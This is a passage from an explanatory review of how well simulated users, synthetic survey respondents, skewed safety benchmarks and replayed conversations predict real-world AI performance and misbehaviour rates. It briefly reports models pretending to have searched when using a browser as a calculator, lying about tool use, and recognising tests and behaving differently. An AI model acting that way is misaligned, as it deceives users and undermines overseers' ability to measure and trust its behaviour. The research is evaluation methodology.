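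Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much closer agreement on the safety of whole models. They had models from four companies answer 10,000 messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations from 2023 and 2024, and asked GPT-5.4 to identify misaligned behaviour. They compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models had both scores, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. They caution that both methods may mostly measure a model's general quality. Safety scores also improved over time on both measures, which makes the methods more likely to agree when comparing an old model with a new one. The result is therefore weaker evidence about two models of similar age, or about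 one particular failure.

The ranking of two systems can reverse when real users replace simulated ones if the systems differ in a skill that simulated users rarely require. Suppose agent A is excellent when customers supply all the details but poor at asking for missing ones, and agent B is good at both. If 90% of simulated customers and 40% of real ones supply all the details, the success rates might be as follows.

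| | All details supplied | Details missing | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 50% | 77% | 62% |
| Agent B | 75% | 70% | 74.5% | 72% |

Reweighting the results could restore the right order, but only if some simulated customers leave details out.

### Artificial survey respondents

Survey researchers have studied absolute estimates more closely than most researchers, because surveys are meant to estimate something about a population. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, with 68 questions about their attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. Each model received a description of a real respondent and answered as that person. The researchers scored how well the simulated answers preserved the statistical properties of the real data, including the relationships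 between answers.

The best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that reproduces how often each answer occurs and how answers vary together, scored 0.82. The real answers of the same people scored 0.89. The copula required real answers from other employees, so researchers without them can't use it.

The artificial answers usually showed the right direction of relationships, but they also produced statistically significant effects where the human answers had none. This happened for four of the seven chains of influence that the researchers tested, such as an attitude affecting performance through engagement. Statistical models trained on the artificial answers also predicted real people's responses less accurately than guessing the average each time. Researchers could use artificial respondents to try out a questionnaire, but using them to test for effects would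 risk publishing ones that don't exist.

### Correcting generated answers with a few real ones

A small sample of real people can make an estimate from generated answers valid. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this on a question about diet and two about public opinion. Suppose researchers want to know how many calories 8,500 people eat per day, and they know each person's age, sex and income. With invented figures, the correction works like this:

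1. They choose 100 of the people at random and ask them. The answers average 1,780.
2. A language model generates an answer for each of the same 100 people from their personal details. These answers average 2,310, which is 530 too high.
3. The model generates answers for the other 8,400 people in the same way. These average 2,300.
4. The researchers subtract the 530 and get an estimate of 1,770.

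This works even if the model is badly biased, because a random sample of 100 gives an unbiased estimate of the model's average error for everyone else. It fails if the 100 are volunteers who differ from the rest, or if the researchers change the prompt between steps 2 and 3. A more general version gives the generated answers a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = λ × (average generated answer for the others) + average over the 100 of (real answer − λ × generated answer).

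The steps above use λ = 1. With λ = 0, the estimate is the average of the 100 real answers. The best value depends on how well the model predicts differences between individuals. With very many generated answers, the best λ reduces the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² times the variance of that average, where ρ is the correlation between people's real and generated answers. A correlation of 0.35 makes the estimate as precise as an average of about 114 real answers, and a correlation of 0.71 makes it as precise as an average of about 200.

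Without correction, estimates from the four methods of generating answers were off by 35% to 86% on average. Correction with a well-chosen λ reduced the average errors to between 3% and 5%. But the generated answers contributed little to this improvement, since 100 randomly chosen people give an unbiased estimate on their own. The generated answers increased precision by an average of 1% to 7%, depending on the method, and by at most 14%, for the question about diet. With λ fixed at 1, noise in the generated answers made the estimates only as precise as those from 57 to 68 real answers alone. Krsteski and colleagues also found that most of the real answers were more useful for correction than for fine-tuning the generator.

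The hospital could apply the same method to its classifier. A language model would judge whether the classifier sorted each of 10,000 real messages correctly, and a nurse would judge a random 300 of them. The hospital would then use the average difference between their judgments on those 300 to correct the language model's estimate of the classifier's overall error rate. Those 300 messages would probably include only about three emergencies, so the hospital would need the weighted sample described earlier to estimate how many emergencies the classifier misses.

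### A safety benchmark with no safe text

Even realistic test cases with correct labels can give a useless score if the mix of categories is wrong. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a filter that detects hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm in Polish text. It tests the filter on Gadzi Język, a public benchmark of 520 prompts drawn from an earlier collection of harmful requests. None of the prompts is safe, and 505 are labelled "crime".

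They used part of the benchmark to tune the filter and the other 333 prompts to test it. One of their scores was micro F1, which pools the decisions for all five categories:

micro F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed labels).

A program that always answers "crime" without reading the text makes 322 correct flags and 11 false ones, and misses the 53 labels in other categories. Its score is 644 / (644 + 11 + 53), or 0.91. Baszta scored 0.93. Sójka, an established Polish filter, scored 0.90, slightly below the program that always answers "crime".

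The tuning did more damage than the misleading score. Because almost every prompt counted as a crime, the procedure did not penalize flagging too much, and it set the threshold for "crime" at a probability of 2.5%. At that threshold, the filter flagged 100% of safe text. The benchmark has no safe text, so it could not reveal this. In use, the share of alarms that were right would have been no higher than the share of crimes among all the texts the filter checked. Górski and colleagues then tuned the same filter on a different set, in which 1,741 of 4,522 texts were safe. It now flagged 5.5% of safe text, but its micro F1 on the whole Polish benchmark fell from 0.93 to 0.78, so anyone choosing by benchmark score would have picked the unusable first version.

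The benchmark was also unreliable for ranking filters. Baszta led Sójka by 0.70 to 0.62 on macro-F1 when only one of them was tuned. With both tuned, Sójka led by 0.78 to 0.71, but the margin of error was wide enough that either filter could be better, partly because only four of the 520 prompts are vulgar.

### Failure rates from replayed conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes an OpenAI method that uses real conversations instead of invented test cases. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of replies with each kind as a forecast, and compare it with the rate in real conversations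 after release.

They compared these forecasts with forecasts from "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying ordinary conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13, about what chance would give. Both sets of messages came from real users, so the difference in accuracy probably comes from how the messages were selected. Like the very ill patients in a case-control study, the challenging prompts represent only one end of the range.

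Forecasts of the size of a rate were rougher, usually within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

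Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. They did better mainly where rates changed substantially. A company with real traffic may therefore learn as much from the previous model's failure rate as from a replay, unless the new model behaves quite differently.

Models can often recognise an invented test, and may behave differently when they do. Replaying also avoids this problem, which realistic proportions would not solve. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests about 99% or more of those from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

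Researchers outside the company can replay public conversations instead. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public dataset, were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. But WildChat contains mostly short chats, and Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tool use.

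Very rare failures are beyond the reach of ordinary replays. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Invented scenarios can show that such a failure is possible and how often it happens in a given situation. Its frequency in use also depends on how often that situation arises:

frequency = sum over situations of (share of real conversations × failure rate in that situation).

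Suppose a chatbot misses 20% of the heart attacks that patients describe calmly in generated cases, and the same share of real ones. If one real message in 10,000 calmly describes a heart attack, the chatbot will miss 2 heart attacks per 100,000 messages. If one in 1,000 does, it will miss 20. A generated test can estimate the 20% if its cases are realistic, but estimating how often such messages occur requires data from real users.

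### What a developer can rely on

The evidence supports using generated cases to rank systems when the systems differ widely and the test includes vague, impatient and mistaken users. It doesn't support relying on an absolute score that hasn't been corrected with a random sample of real cases, or using invented scenarios alone to estimate how often a failure occurs.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. The hospital could likewise use generated messages to narrow ten classifiers to two or three. It would then need real messages to choose the best one and estimate how many emergencies its staff would miss.
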